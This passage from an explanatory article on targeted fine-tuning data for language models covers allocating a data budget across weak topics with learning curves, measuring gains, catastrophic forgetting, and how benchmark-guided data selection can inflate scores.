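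$$\text{loss}_t(n) = b_t\, n^{-a_t}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples on the topic, $b_t$ sets the height of the curve and $a_t$ sets how steeply it falls. The software then chooses the amounts that minimise the average loss and the differences between subsets together, and refits the curves as new data arrives.

In one example, two subsets of equal size have losses of 5 and 3. All the new data goes to the first subset because its learning curve is steep and the second's is nearly flat, not because its loss is higher. The first subset's loss then falls to 2.

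The same kind of curve, applied to error rates, extends the geometry and chemistry example to larger budgets. Suppose the model has already seen 1,000 examples on each topic, and the next 1,000 would have the effects given earlier. The table shows the gain in average accuracy across the two topics.

| Division of the new data | 1,000 new examples | 10,000 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| All to geometry, the weaker topic | +1.0 | +3.3 |
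| By failure rate (62.5% to geometry) | +2.7 | +10.3 |
| Equal shares | +3.1 | +10.8 |
| Best division | +4.0 (all to chemistry) | +11.0 (30% to geometry) |

The choice of topics matters a great deal when the budget is small. As it grows, chemistry's curve flattens, the best split starts to include geometry, and any reasonable split does almost as well. This also fits the small difference between targeted and uniform data in *IndustryLLM*, where the budget was large.

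*Data Acquisition for Improving Machine Learning Models* (2021) found a similar pattern when it compared two rules for dividing a data budget among subsets. One divides the budget in proportion to each subset's estimated usefulness, and the other uses the square root of the usefulness, which spreads the data more evenly. The proportional rule did better for budgets up to about a fifth of the existing data, and the square-root rule did better for larger ones, although the differences were small.

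The gains are hard to estimate. By the usual formula for comparing two scores, reliably detecting chemistry's rise from 70% to 78% takes about 470 test questions before and after training, while detecting geometry's rise from 50% to 52% takes nearly 9,800. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions reduces these numbers, but a developer will often know only that one topic improved clearly and another didn't, which is usually enough to decide which topic the next batch of training data should cover.

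### Losses in other topics

Training on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse at other tasks, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Even a small loss on the other topics can outweigh the gain on a weak one, because they make up most of the benchmark. If a weak topic makes up 3% of a benchmark and improves by 20 points, the average rises by 0.6 points, but a one-point loss on the other 97% lowers it by 0.97 points.

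The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which means mixing old training data with the new. General text made up about 60 billion of the 100 billion tokens that Alibaba's team used for *IndustryLLM*, and its share rose to 80% in the final stage. But replay requires the original data, and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that developers who adapt someone else's model rarely have it. That paper proposes taking smaller training steps when the model's errors on the new data are large, since steps taken then do the most damage to what it already knows.

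The form of the new data also matters. In another of the Alibaba team's small experiments, training on industrial documents rewritten in a single style raised the score on the company's own industrial benchmark by 5.1 points, but the MMLU-Pro score was about a point lower than with the raw documents. Training on documents rewritten in many genres and styles raised the industrial score by 6.7 points, and the MMLU-Pro score was slightly higher than with the raw documents.

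Knowledge tests don't detect everything a model loses in further training. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of several model families, found that further training changed models' robustness and default behaviour particularly strongly. Training on example answers caused much more forgetting than training on preferences between answers. The common remedies mostly involved a trade-off, because whatever preserved old abilities also slowed the learning of new ones.

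Rajbahadur and colleagues released new data only if scores on AIME and MATH fell by no more than one point. With the improved coding data, MATH went from 93.3% to 93.0% and AIME rose from 53.3% to 57.8%. However, they ran AIME only three times. If each run used one year's 30 questions, one answer out of the 90 changes the score by 1.1 points, so a single unlucky answer could block a harmless change, and a real loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

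Training on one topic can also improve accuracy on related topics. Renduchintala and Bhatia found that training on text for one kind of grammatical contrast often improved related kinds and sometimes worsened others, and they could not explain which would improve and which would worsen. Average scores across all 67 kinds mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Training to the test

A developer who uses a benchmark to choose training data can no longer treat its score as an independent measure, even if no test questions leak into that data. If the data imitates the benchmark's wording, format and recurring tricks, the model can improve on the benchmark without improving as much on the subject.

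The EvalTree experiment is somewhat exposed to this. The writer model received benchmark questions as examples, with an instruction not to copy them, and the final test used other questions from the same benchmark. The gains hold for questions like those in MATH. A second benchmark on the same skills, written by different people, would show whether the trained model had learned trigonometry more generally or only how to answer MATH's style of trigonometry questions.

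Rajbahadur and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They found the failures on Codeforces, but the gain was larger on LiveCodeBench (6.1 points) than on Codeforces (2.6 points). If the data had been fitted only to the quirks of the Codeforces problems, the larger gain would have been on Codeforces.

Alibaba's team removed exact copies of its industrial benchmark questions from the training data and filtered out text that overlapped with them. But the model's mistakes on that benchmark had guided several rounds of changes to the data, so the team describes the benchmark as a development tool rather than a blind test.

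Repeated rounds also favour versions that score well by chance. If a developer trains ten equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points above the average. Reporting that score would suggest progress where there was none. A developer who plans several rounds therefore needs one set of items for finding weak topics, another for choosing between versions, and a third that stays unused until the final version is ready.
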